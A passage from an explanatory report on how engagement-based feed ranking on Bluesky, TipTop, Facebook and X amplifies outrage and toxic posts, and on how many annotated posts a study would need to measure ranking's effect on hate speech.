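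Timing also affects the result. On Bluesky, the amplification of outrage roughly doubled within a few weeks, from 37% to 79%, although the researchers hadn't changed the algorithm. After the election, people may have posted more outrage or reacted to it more. Kalra's experiment took place in a quieter period. The amplification measured on one platform in one month is therefore not a fixed property of engagement-based ranking.

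These ratios leave out the extra posts people view in a ranked feed, so the number of hostile posts a person sees is likely to rise by more than the table shows, as it did on TipTop.

Like the audits, the four experiments can't show how ranking changes what people write, because even Kalra's experiment changed the feeds of only 1% of TipTop's users.

### What it would take to measure hate speech

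None of the four studies reports how ranking affects hate speech as annotators defined it for the samples of tweets. The closest measures are slurs on Facebook and toxic political posts on TipTop. The obstacle is again the number of posts annotators would have to read. If hate speech makes up 0.29% of a chronological feed and ranking multiplies that share by 1.15, as it did for toxic posts on Bluesky, annotators would need to label about 260,000 posts from each feed to detect the difference reliably. If ranking multiplied it by 1.5, they would need to label about 27,000 from each.

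Gauthier and colleagues' extension collected slightly more posts than the larger number. Annotating all of them would take about as much work as the 2026 moderation audit. It would take less if popular posts appeared in many people's feeds, because annotators could label each one once. But those repeated posts would also make the estimate less precise. The result would describe X in the summer of 2023, before the company rebuilt its ranking.
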